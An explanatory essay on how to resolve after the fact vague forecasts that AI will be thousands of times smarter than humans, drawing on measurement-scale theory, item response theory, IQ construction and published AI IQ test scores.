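# Resolving vague quantitative claims about machine intelligence after the fact

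## Forecasts stated as multiples of human intelligence

Many public forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) describe a future machine as many times smarter than a human, as having an IQ in the thousands, or as many times more intelligent than everyone alive combined. One of the best known comes from Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. At the company's annual meeting on 21 June 2024, Son told shareholders that AI might be "10,000 times smarter" than humans by 2035 (AI News, 2024). In a signed letter to shareholders the same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) defined ASI as AI ten thousand times more intelligent than humans and expected it in about ten years.

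Son's forecast of AI 10,000 times as intelligent as a person by 2035 gives a number and a date, which is more than most predictions offer, but no instrument can measure that ratio. Someone checking the forecast in 2035 could look at exam scores, the length of the jobs AI finishes alone, or the computing power in the world's data centres, and the answers would probably disagree. Son's letter includes one consequence that a statistician could count: ASI "could reduce traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level". This is a poor test because "could" doesn't commit Son to the reduction happening, old cars stay on the road for years after better ones go on sale, and ordinary driving software might cut accidents steeply without superintelligence.

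The *resolution* of a forecast is the decision, made after its date has passed, on whether or how far it came true. The *resolver* is the person, panel, market process or program that makes that decision. A *reading* is one definite interpretation of a vague forecast, precise enough to check, and a *yardstick* is the measurement that stands in for "intelligence" when the resolver checks it. For example, one harsh reading of Son's forecast is "In 2035 Japan will record at most one ten-thousandth of the traffic accidents it recorded in 2024", and its yardstick is the accident count.

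### Four forms of the claim

Son's 2024 forecast is stated as a multiple of human intelligence, which is the most common form and is still in use. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in a post that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang said he thought superintelligence was coming soon but gave no date for a machine that capable. "In every field" is also a strict condition if taken literally, since the claim would be false if the machine were only 900 times better in a single field.

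Other forecasters state their predictions as IQ scores. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that Son, speaking at a telecoms congress in Barcelona in February 2017, predicted that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's within 30 years. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, so the prediction literally means an IQ of 100,000, a score that no IQ test can produce.

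A third form takes all of humanity as its unit, and its classic example is unusual because the forecaster showed his working. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, his book of 2005, set 2045 as the date of what he calls the Singularity, a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. The nonbiological intelligence created in that year, he wrote, will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The billion comes out of a short calculation:

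- One human brain needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce its functions. Ten billion people (Kurzweil rounds up) therefore come to 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, or 10³⁵ calculations per second.
- 10³⁵ divided by 10²⁶ is 10⁹, one billion.

The multiple therefore measures computing hardware. A resolver in 2045 could, with some effort, check the billion by counting the chips made that year, but would learn rather little about intelligence. Kurzweil thought software was needed too, and expected scientists to supply it by reverse-engineering the brain, but the multiple does not include it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, points to other gaps. Kurzweil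 compares the hardware made in one year with the whole stock of human brains, though AI Impacts thinks the difference is small in practice. More seriously, he gives no clear reason why the threshold should be a billion. By his own figures, each year's new hardware will equal all human brains in the early 2030s, yet he does not count that as the Singularity.

The multiple is also far more sensitive than the date to the estimate of the brain's computing needs. Kurzweil notes that if he has underestimated those needs by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would arrive only about eight years later, because he expects computing to grow so fast. But he gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and dividing by that figure reduces his multiple for 2045 from a billion to a million.

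Finally, some speakers forecast a rate of growth. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a summit in Riyadh on 29 October 2024 that AI was "getting 10 times better per year", which would make it 10,000 times better in four years. "Maybe 100,000 times," he added, according to the excerpts in New Atlas' *Elon Musk*. Tenfold annual growth does give 10,000 after four years, but reaching 100,000 would take nearly eighteenfold annual growth, almost double the rate he had just given. Musk conceded that the pace is "a difficult thing to quantify exactly".

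### What the claims leave open

Before checking any of these forecasts, a resolver needs to know four things: the quantity that is supposed to grow, a unit in which multiples of it are meaningful, the people the machine is compared with, and the date and its conditions. The four forms of forecast omit different items from this list.

| Form and example | Quantity | Unit | Reference group | Date and conditions |
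|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of a human (Son, 2024: 10,000 times) | Open | Open | "Humans": average, best or all together | About ten years; no conditions |
| IQ figure (Son, 2017: 1,000 times the average) | Performance on an unnamed test | IQ points, which may not multiply | The average human | Within 30 years; no conditions |
| Multiple of all humanity (Kurzweil, 2005: a billion times) | Computing capacity | Calculations per second | Everyone alive in 2005 | Hardware made in 2045 |
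| Rate of growth (Musk, 2024: 10 times a year) | Open | Open | None: AI against its earlier self | Every year, with no end date |

The most serious of these gaps is that the quantity is undefined, and this may not be the speakers' fault. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that this ability "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". A system may do very well on an IQ test and fail at something obvious, and neither result settles how intelligent it is overall. If the paper is right, Son could not have filled the gap by thinking harder about his sentence. Anyone who resolves the forecast has to make a partly arbitrary choice, and should say so.

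People who agree on what to measure can still disagree about how many times smarter a machine has become. Suppose they measure how well it answers medical questions, and its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99%. It is 100 times better if they compare error rates, but only about 1.01 times better if they compare the share of correct answers. Both calculations are correct, and the phrase "times smarter" doesn't specify which to use.

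The reference group can matter even more than the multiple. Press accounts of Son's June 2024 speech differ on who the machine would surpass. In Daniel (2024), *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, it outdoes "even the most intelligent person on the planet", while other accounts say only "humans". Son reportedly put a genius at up to ten times an average person, so by his own estimate that change of wording could raise the bar tenfold. Changing from one person to everybody makes a far larger difference. In October 2023, according to Reuters' *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years* (2023), Son said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his 2024 letter describes as the lesser stage on the way to ASI, would be ten times more intelligent than all humans put together. If each of eight billion people simply counts as one unit,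 and "humans" in 2024 meant one human, the AGI of the 2023 forecast would be eight million times smarter than the ASI of the 2024 forecast. Nobody supposes Son meant that, but a resolver who looked only at the multiples, 10 and 10,000, would put the two forecasts in the wrong order.

Forecasts stated as growth rates have the opposite problem, because they don't compare AI with humans. AI that is 10,000 times better than the AI of 2024 might be far more capable than people or only as capable as they are, depending on how AI compared with people in 2024.

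Even a forecast with a clear date can be hard to resolve if its other conditions are vague. Son's letter describes ASI as the culmination of a network of AGI models that stimulate one another, but the ten-thousandfold multiple could apply to the network or to each model in it. A company running a million copies of one system might have a smarter machine or only a larger workforce. It is also unclear whether a model counts if it exists only inside a laboratory or costs more to run than the experts it outperforms. The human baseline may change too. Kurzweil fixed his at "today", meaning 2005, but Son did not fix his, and people in 2035 will presumably have AI to help them.

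### Criteria fixed before the outcome, and after it

Anyone who wants to check a forecast can close these gaps before or after the outcome. Beforehand, the forecaster and the critics can agree on a measure, a reference group and a closing date. The forecaster can still object that this is not what he meant, or keep the measure and lower the number. Other people can make rival forecasts on the same terms. On the closing date, the resolver only has to check the result against those terms.

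A forecast stated as a multiple of human intelligence is harder to interpret after the fact, mainly because the resolver already knows what happened. The resolver can see which verdict each reading would produce, so choosing a reading amounts to choosing the verdict. Even a resolver acting in good faith can find one reading more natural because of the result. The forecaster's account is also less reliable by then, since forecasters have reason to remember having meant whatever came true. Some evidence will also be missing. If the best measure in 2035 is a test that nobody took in 2024, no one can go back and test the people of 2024.

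In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) judged that the first forecast had failed and that the second was the same forecast with its date quietly moved back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, tested the first forecast by asking whether machines still struggle with things that smart people can usually do, and he found plenty, such as not making things up. That is a reasonable reading, but he applied it in 2026, after the deadline had passed. A resolver who took "smarter than any one human" to mean "knows more than any one human" might have reached the opposite verdict on the same facts. The two forecasts are also not plainly the same,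 since the second leaves out physical work and requires superhuman results at everything else. Marcus says that he offered to bet a million dollars both times and that Musk did not respond. A bet would have required them to write down terms before either knew the outcome.

### Whether to score such claims at all

These claims are worth checking because they influence spending and reach governments. After dating ASI to 2035, Son defended a cumulative $9 trillion of spending on AI at the same Riyadh summit as "not too big, maybe too small", because he expected it to bring in about $4 trillion of net income a year; The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* (2024) reports both figures. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI was growing in capability "by perhaps five or tenfold per year". Wang's thousandfold machine is a premise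 in an argument about what the industry should refuse to build. People will act on some of these numbers, and if nobody checks them, a forecaster who says 10,000 will keep the same authority as one who says 10, because there will be no record of which was more accurate.

An opposing view is that such figures are rhetoric and that scoring them is a category mistake. The day after the Riyadh speeches, Marcus wrote that "10,000 times smarter" is a round number with no real meaning, and that "quantitative vibes are still just vibes". Some speakers come close to agreeing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that AI moves up by about one standard deviation of IQ every year, but he called this "just a vibe or spiritual answer" (quoted in Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*). SoftBank warns on its page for the June 2024 meeting, *The 44th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders*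 (2024), that its forecasts are forward-looking statements which it has no duty to update, and that anyone who relies on the webcasts does so at their own risk. A resolver who marks a forecast "true" on a charitable reading also credits the speaker with a precision the speaker never committed to.

The objection seems right for Altman's remark. He disowned the number as he gave it, so a resolver should not try to score it. The objection is much weaker against Son. SoftBank's disclaimer is standard and also covers its ordinary business plans, which nobody calls meaningless. Son has called the ten-thousandfold machine "my definition of ASI", given a year for it, and asked investors to weigh trillions of dollars with it in mind. He was still defining ASI the same way at the shareholders' meeting of June 2026, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026).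 Marcus himself gives a good reason to keep track of such forecasts. Fund managers typically collect about 2% of what they invest, whether or not it pays off, so a plausible story with a big number in it is worth a lot of money to them. Their fee on $9 trillion would be $180 billion. If Marcus is right that the multiple means nothing, an honest resolver should be able to show it by trying the plausible readings and recording that the forecast cannot be resolved.

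## What "times smarter" can mean on a scale

Calling one thing "twice" another makes sense only on a scale whose zero means "none". One building can be twice as tall as another, but it makes no sense to call a 20°C afternoon twice as hot as a 10°C one, however accurate the thermometer, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. Psychologists and philosophers of science have a theory of which comparisons each kind of scale supports, and it applies directly to forecasts of machines 1,000 or 10,000 times smarter than people.

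### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

In the early 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types. Nominal scales use numbers only as names, as on football shirts. The other three matter for intelligence:

- On an *ordinal scale* the numbers show order and nothing else. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Squaring all ten numbers would give an equally good scale with diamond at 100, because an ordinal scale permits any rescaling that keeps the order.
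- On an *interval scale* equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Users may multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as they do when they turn Celsius into Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32).
- On a *ratio scale* zero means that there is none of the quantity. Only the unit can change, as from metres to feet, so the one permitted rescaling is multiplication by a positive constant.

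In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959), the philosopher Patrick Suppes made this into a test. He proposed that a statement with numbers in it is empirically meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every rescaling that the scale permits. "Twice as tall" passes because the ratio of two heights is the same in metres and in feet. "Twice as hot" fails because the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F, a ratio of 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero (−273°C), the ratio is 1.04. Comparisons of temperature differences pass the test. The step from 0°C to 10°C equals the step from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees.

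Suppose a person has intelligence *h* on an interval scale and a machine has *m* = 10,000*h*. A permitted rescaling changes these values to *ah* + *b* and *am* + *b*. The second is still 10,000 times the first only if *b* = 10,000*b*, so *b* must be zero. A forecast that a machine will be 10,000 times as intelligent as a person is therefore meaningful only if the scale's zero is fixed.

Tests of ability do not meet that condition, and they may not even reach the interval level. Suppes listed intelligence among the ordinal measurements, next to the hardness of minerals. A 1959 table by Stevens, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which give a person's distance from the group average as IQ does, as interval, but with a question mark. The psychologist Arthur Jensen (2006), in *Clocking the Mind*, was stricter, arguing that all tests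 built from questions or ratings are essentially ordinal. Test makers can treat the scores as an interval scale if they assume that ability follows a bell curve, which he thought plausible but unproven. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, was more willing to accept an interval scale but agreed that no ratio scale of intelligence yet existed.

Length has a ratio scale because people can lay two rods end to end and find a third that matches them. Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce, with David Krantz and Amos Tversky, built a general theory out of such cases. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe it as a study of when, and how uniquely, observations can be recoded as familiar mathematical structures. Nobody has an equivalent of laying rods end to end for minds. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence tests. According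 to Martin (1997), in *La mesure en psychologie de Binet à Thurstone, 1900-1930*, they held that their test ranked children without measuring them, because intellectual qualities cannot be superposed as lengths can.

The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that software designers who build Stevens's types into their programs ignore decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mostly about which statistics an analyst may compute, and it does little to defend "10,000 times smarter". Dzhafarov raises a more useful objection in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*. He argues that anyone can make an unambiguous but "meaningless" statement meaningful by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "20°C is twice 10°C" becomes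 "the afternoon was twice as far above the freezing point of water as the morning", which is true on any thermometer. A forecaster could likewise predict that the gap between the machine and an expert will be ten times the gap between the expert and a novice, which needs only an interval scale. Son and Wang named no such reference points, so a resolver who adds them is writing a new forecast.

### One gap in ability, several multiples

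Test makers have a better tool than counting right answers. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place people and questions on the same scale, so that the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

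where *p* is the probability of success. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds: a person who succeeds three times for every failure has odds of 3 and a success rate of 75%. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. If ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%. Statisticians start from a large table of right and wrong answers and look for the abilities and difficulties that reproduce it best.

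Suppose a machine's ability exceeds a person's by 2.3. Raising *e* to the power 2.3 gives about 10, so the machine has ten times the person's odds of answering correctly on every question, easy or hard. The effect on success and error rates depends on how likely the person was to answer correctly.

| Person's success rate | Machine's success rate | Odds multiply by | Success rate multiplies by | Error rate divides by |
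|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 10 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 91% | 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 |

As with the medical questions earlier, success rates and error rates give different multiples, and which is larger depends on how hard the question is. All of these multiples are meaningful by Suppes's rule, since a probability can't be rescaled, but they are multiples of odds, successes and errors, not of ability. Dividing one ability by the other doesn't settle which multiple to prefer, because the ratio depends on where the scale's zero is placed. Adding 9 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the model's predictions, but it turns abilities of 1 and 3.3 into 10 and 12.3, and a ratio of 3.3 into 1.23. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* argued for Rasch's approach and criticized ability scales for having "no zero point and no regular unit".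 The model supplies a regular unit if the answers fit it, but it still has no natural zero, as Jensen pointed out.

The odds column supports one reasonable reading of "10,000 times smarter": 10,000 times the odds of success on any question, which is an ability gap of 9.2. Such a machine would answer 99.99% of the questions that a person gets right half the time. It would solve about 1% of the problems that a person solves once in a million attempts. This is impressive, but probably far from what listeners imagine.

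Some people are already 10,000 times better at chess than others, if "better" is measured by the odds of winning. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) describes this kind of measurement as a Bradley-Terry-Luce system, in which each player has a strength and the ratio of two strengths gives the odds that one player beats the other. A player with zero strength would lose to everybody, so strength is a true ratio scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are a logarithm of strength, on which 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. "10,000 times better" is therefore 1,600 points, roughly the gap between a casual player rated 1,000 and a strong grandmaster rated 2,600, whom nobody considers a superintelligence.

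Winning odds suit chess because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning, but they are an imperfect measure even there. By this measure, an engine that never loses or draws against humans would be infinitely stronger than they are. In a game with more luck, such as backgammon, the same superiority in skill produces much smaller odds. Outside games, questions differ in how sharply they separate the able from the less able, so most working models multiply the ability gap by a slope that varies from question to question. A gap of 2.3 means tenfold odds with a slope of 1, a hundredfold with a slope of 2, and about threefold with a slope of one half. A resolver who wants a single multiple therefore has to choose the questions first.

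### Attempts to find the zero of intelligence

One response to the missing zero is to look for it, as the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone tried to do in 1928. He had shown in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* that the usual unit, based on the spread of scores within an age group, changed size from one age to the next. To fix this, he used a method he had published in 1925 as *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, which relies on questions that children of two different ages have both attempted. Each question has one true difficulty, so its position relative to the seven-year-olds and its position relative to the eight-year-olds must be the same point on a shared scale. With enough shared questions, and assuming that ability follows a bell curve within each age, Thurstone could put the average and spread of every age group on one scale.

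Thurstone then noticed that the spread rose linearly with the average, and he took the average at which the spread would reach zero as the absolute zero. For example, if one age group averaged 100 with a spread of 10, and an older one averaged 120 with a spread of 14, the spread would fall by 1 for every 5 points of average and reach zero at an average of 50. The younger group would then be 50 units above zero and the older one 70, a ratio of 1.4. Martin reports that across several real tests, the zero fell between a few months before birth and birth. According to Jensen, a newborn has about one-tenth of a ten-year-old's intelligence on this scale, and a ten-year-old has about two-thirds of a twenty-year-old's.

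On this scale, unlike most, "times smarter" has a numerical value. Growing from newborn to adult multiplies intelligence by about 15. A machine 10,000 times as intelligent as an adult would be more than three such steps above the adult, with each step multiplying intelligence by 15 again.

Few psychologists now use the scale. Jensen questions two of its assumptions: that Thurstone's intervals were equal across all the ages he tested, and that the tests measured the same trait in small children and adults. The last inference is also weak. If nobody can have less than zero intelligence, a group that averages zero must have no spread, but a group with no spread need not average zero. A thousand identical copies of an AI model have no spread in ability, yet their ability is not zero. Physicists found the zero of temperature from a theory of heat, which predicts that molecules stop moving there,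 but no theory of intelligence makes a comparable prediction.

Jensen proposed starting from a measurement that already has a zero. Reaction time in milliseconds is a ratio scale, and people who react faster tend to score higher on ability tests. He wanted psychologists to build their science on such timings and, according to Haier, argued that the timings could replace the concept of intelligence altogether.

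Replacing test scores with reaction times would lose much of the information in the scores. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people around Glasgow, aged about 30, 50 and 69. Participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen, then did a harder version with four digits and four buttons. They also took a 65-question test of general ability. The correlation between ability and reaction time was between −0.27 and −0.32 for the simple task, depending on age, and between −0.44 and −0.53 for the four-button task. Even the four-button task therefore accounts for at most 28% of the variation in test scores (0.53 squared). The relation between ability and simple reaction time was also steeper among low scorers, so a given saving in milliseconds corresponds to different amounts of ability in different people.

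On average, the 30-year-olds were 1.22 times as fast as the 69-year-olds on the simple task and 1.35 times as fast on the four-button task, and they answered 1.39 times as many questions correctly. All three ratios are sound, but there is no way to tell which of them, if any, is the ratio of intelligence. The proposal fails outright for machines. The 30-year-olds needed 290 milliseconds to press the button, and a cheap electronic circuit can react in less than a ten-thousandth of that, 29 microseconds, so it would count as more than 10,000 times as intelligent as they are.

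### Quantities that already have a zero

Another option is to measure something other than intelligence. When software companies talk of a "10x engineer", they mean someone who gets far more done, not someone ten times as intelligent. Time, cost, errors and headcount all have true zeros, so a resolver can meaningfully say that one amount is ten times another, though each measure brings its own assumptions.

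"Times smarter" could refer to speed. A machine 10,000 times as fast as an expert would finish an eight-hour job in about three seconds. The comparison assumes that the work is equally good and that the expert can do the job at all. Superior intelligence would show most clearly in something like proving a theorem that no human can prove, but then there is no human time to compare with. Operators can also increase the multiple by running the same model on more or faster chips, which doesn't make the model more intelligent. A resolver could instead use the length of the jobs that a machine can complete, but would have to assume that a job that takes people twice as long requires twice the capability.

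One advantage of measuring intelligence by cost is that buyers care about it. On this reading, a model "10,000 times smarter" would produce a consultant's $2,000 report for 20 cents. But prices move for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A company could make its model "twice as smart" by halving its charges, and the same model would earn a higher multiple in Zurich than in Manila because Swiss consultants are paid more. The resolver has to specify the quality of the work, the place and the year, and decide whether a price below the cost of running the model counts.

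Error rates look closer to what people mean by intelligence. If doctors misread 5% of a set of scans, a machine with a ten-thousandth of their error rate would misread one in 200,000. Checking this would require millions of scans and an answer key with fewer mistakes than the machine, and few fields have either. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, so a missed tumour counts as much as a mislabelled left lung. The result depends on the test set too. Adding a few questions with wrong official answers would limit the multiple for even the most capable machine, because its correct answers to them would be marked as errors.

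Forecasts about "all humans combined" suggest measuring a machine's intelligence by the number of people it can match. This assumes that people's abilities add up. They do for work that divides neatly, such as transcribing recordings, where 10,000 typists produce about 10,000 times as much as one. But for a problem that only one person needs to solve, if each person independently has probability *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one half, 14 people are enough to reach 99.99%, so in a group of 10,000 the other 9,986 add almost nothing. When *p* is one in 10,000, all 10,000 people together have a 63% chance. When *p* is zero, no number of people helps. Whether "as smart as 10,000 people" is a modest or an extreme demand therefore depends on the task.

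The substitutes can still be useful. A finding that AI cut the cost of reviewing contracts 10,000-fold would be precise, checkable and important. It would mislead only if the resolver reported it as a 10,000-fold rise in intelligence.

### Whether general capability has a vertical axis

Graphs of AI progress need a measure on the vertical axis, and sceptics argue that no available measure deserves the label "capability". For a test score to qualify, it has to track the skill it is meant to measure, and that skill has to track capability in general. Both relationships can be loose if the scores are used only for ranking. For example, a pianist who plays scales faster than another is probably the better pianist. But "twice as good" requires both relationships to preserve proportions almost exactly, and playing scales twice as fast plainly doesn't make a pianist twice as good.

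Item response theory does not solve this problem. Its equal intervals come from the logistic curve, the S-shaped formula that converts log-odds into success rates, and modellers choose that curve largely by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same answers about as well and give somewhat different intervals. If modellers let each question have its own rising curve of any shape, the data determine only the order of the abilities. If they keep the strict model and select questions that fit it, the scale measures the ability to answer those questions well, but equal steps on it may not be equal steps in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, uses a model of this family. Its numbers depend on a conventional choice of scale, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed that scale.

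This argument succeeds against ratios of general capability. Thurstone's zero rests on assumptions that few now accept, reaction time is a weak proxy, and the substitutes measure something else. But people can also judge some differences in ability to be larger than others, so sceptics who conclude that only rankings are left go too far. The gap between a child learning multiplication and a professor of mathematics is larger than the gap between two professors, and no reasonable scale of mathematical ability would reverse that.

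The sceptics also rely on a prior sense of how large improvements are. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one upgrade would have added more than all previous AI research. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to treat time horizon as capability itself. But it is a reason only because people have some idea of how large these steps were before they see the axis. Requiring a scale to fit these judgments rules out some graphs, even if it doesn't identify a single correct one.

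A better theory might one day give intelligence a scale independent of any particular test, as the theory of heat gave temperature a scale independent of any particular liquid. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists reached that scale by going back and forth between instruments and theory. Intelligence testing has not managed this so far. Gökhan Akbay argues that psychologists spent the twentieth century refining definitions, tests and explanations against one another in a circle, with no benchmark outside the tests. AI researchers may do better, because they can rerun a model as often as they like and alter its parts, but a resolver with a 2035 deadline can't count on having such a scale by then.

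A resolver can already use order, because no permitted rescaling changes it on any of the three types of scale. A machine 10,000 times smarter than a person must at least be smarter. If the machines of 2035 still do worse than people at most of what people mean by intelligence, Son's forecast has failed, and a resolver can judge that without a zero point or a unit. If they do better at everything, the ranking is consistent with his forecast, but equally consistent with a forecast of 2 times or a billion times.

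## Human test scores as the yardstick

If a resolver can rely only on rankings, the natural yardstick is a test that psychologists designed to rank people. An IQ score is a rank, although it looks like an amount of intelligence and forecasters treat it as one.

### How an IQ is made

The earliest IQs were ratios. Binet and Simon's test gave each child a mental age, meaning the age at which the average child does equally well. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University later multiplied the result by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old therefore had an IQ of 125. The method never suited adults, because average scores level off around the end of adolescence while age keeps increasing. A forty-year-old with the abilities of an average twenty-year-old would score 50.

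David Wechsler, an American psychologist, dropped the division in his adult test of 1939, and modern test makers follow him. They give the test to perhaps two thousand people chosen to resemble the population, and work out what share of an age group falls below each raw score. They then match each raw score to the point on a bell curve with the same share below it. The curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. A woman who outscores 84% of her age group is one standard deviation above the mean, so her IQ is 115.

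Nobody measures an amount of intelligence at any step of IQ scoring. If everybody became twice as good at the test, the average IQ would still be 100 once the test makers had recalibrated the scores on a new sample. Something like this happened in the twentieth century, when raw performance rose in many countries by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, and test makers responded by raising the performance needed to score 100.

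| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10,000 | 660 | 1 in 10 to the power 94,600 |

A sample of two thousand contains about three people at 145 or above and probably nobody at 160, so the higher rows come from the formula for the bell curve. Even if test makers tested all eight billion people alive, the highest score would be only about 195. Including everyone who has ever lived, roughly 117 billion people by a common estimate, would raise it to about 201.

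### Son's IQ of 10,000

The multiple of 1,000 that Pressman reported from Son's Barcelona speech of February 2017 is probably a slip, since it was a paraphrase and other reporters give a different number. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters story that the magazine ran an hour and a half after Pressman's, gives an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average human. Total Telecom (2017) gives the same figures, and The Japan Times (2017) attributes the 10,000 to a single computer chip. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) reports that Son used the number again in Riyadh that October and put a genius's IQ at 200. His forecast was therefore an IQ of 10,000 by about 2047, a hundred times the average.

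Fox News covered the Riyadh speech under a headline about robots 100 times smarter than humans. Dividing one IQ by another in this way would make a person with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. That isn't a useful description of the difference, since 70 is roughly where doctors start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Son's own figures are also inconsistent. His genius with an IQ of 200 would be twice as intelligent as an average person, but by 2024 he was putting the ratio at up to ten.

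Son based the figure of 10,000 on the number of transistors on a chip. Futurism's *Son's Predictions* explains that he compared them with the neurons in a brain because both switch on and off. He expected chips to overtake the brain's 30 billion neurons in 2018 (Futurism points out that many estimates are nearer 86 billion) and to have "one million times more" within 30 years. A millionfold increase over 30 years is about one doubling every 18 months, so Son was assuming that the chip industry would continue to grow at about its traditional pace. It is unclear why a million times the transistors should produce a hundred times the IQ, and none of these reports gives a formula.

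No machine could score 10,000 on the modern scale. A system that answered every question perfectly would outrank all eight billion people, but its IQ could only be reported as "above 195". A score of 10,000 would require ranking it against about 10 to the power 94,600 people, far more than the roughly 10 to the power 80 atoms in the observable universe.

The old quotient does give the number a meaning, since an IQ of 10,000 is a mental age 100 times the actual age. A forty-year-old would need a mental age of 4,000, which has no average to compare with because no one lives that long. But a machine can be very young. If a company trains a model for ten weeks and it then performs like an average twenty-year-old, its mental age is 104 times its actual age and its IQ is about 10,400. A resolver who wanted Son to be right could use this precise, checkable reading to declare the forecast fulfilled,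 but Son can't have meant it.

Son also told the Barcelona audience that within 30 years a chip in a shoe would be "smarter than our brain". A resolver can use this claim because it only requires deciding which is smarter, not by how much, and it has a date and a fairly strict hardware limit, which today's data-centre models don't meet. In 2047 a resolver could compare the best system that runs on one small chip with people on a wide range of tests. As with Son's forecast for 2035, a system that did worse than people would refute the figure of 10,000, while one that did better would leave it unresolved.

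### What AI models score

Most published IQs for AI models come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott that uses two tests. One is Mensa Norway's public *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual pattern puzzles and a 25-minute limit. It gives scores only between 85 and 145, and Mensa Norway warns that it does not replace a professional test. Lott wrote the other test himself and kept it offline so that no model could have been trained on the answers, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains.

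Scores on the public test have climbed quickly. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved 25 of the 35 puzzles. According to The Deep Dive, that was enough to beat nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of about 120. Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes charts, lists a top score of 135 in 2025, by OpenAI's o3, and of 145 in 2026. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a still higher score from Tracking AI. But Mensa Norway's scale only runs from 85 to 145, and Tracking AI also gave one version of GPT-4o a 63. Lott must be extending the scale by some rule of his own where the test's makers decline to give a number.

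Models score lower on the private questions. In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on them, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable came next with 130, and other models ranged from about 117 to 123. A Chinese report of the same results, 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), adds that every leading model had scored 130 or lower for the previous year. If GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the leading models of that year, also scored no more than 130 on the private questions, its public score was at least 20 points higher than its private score.

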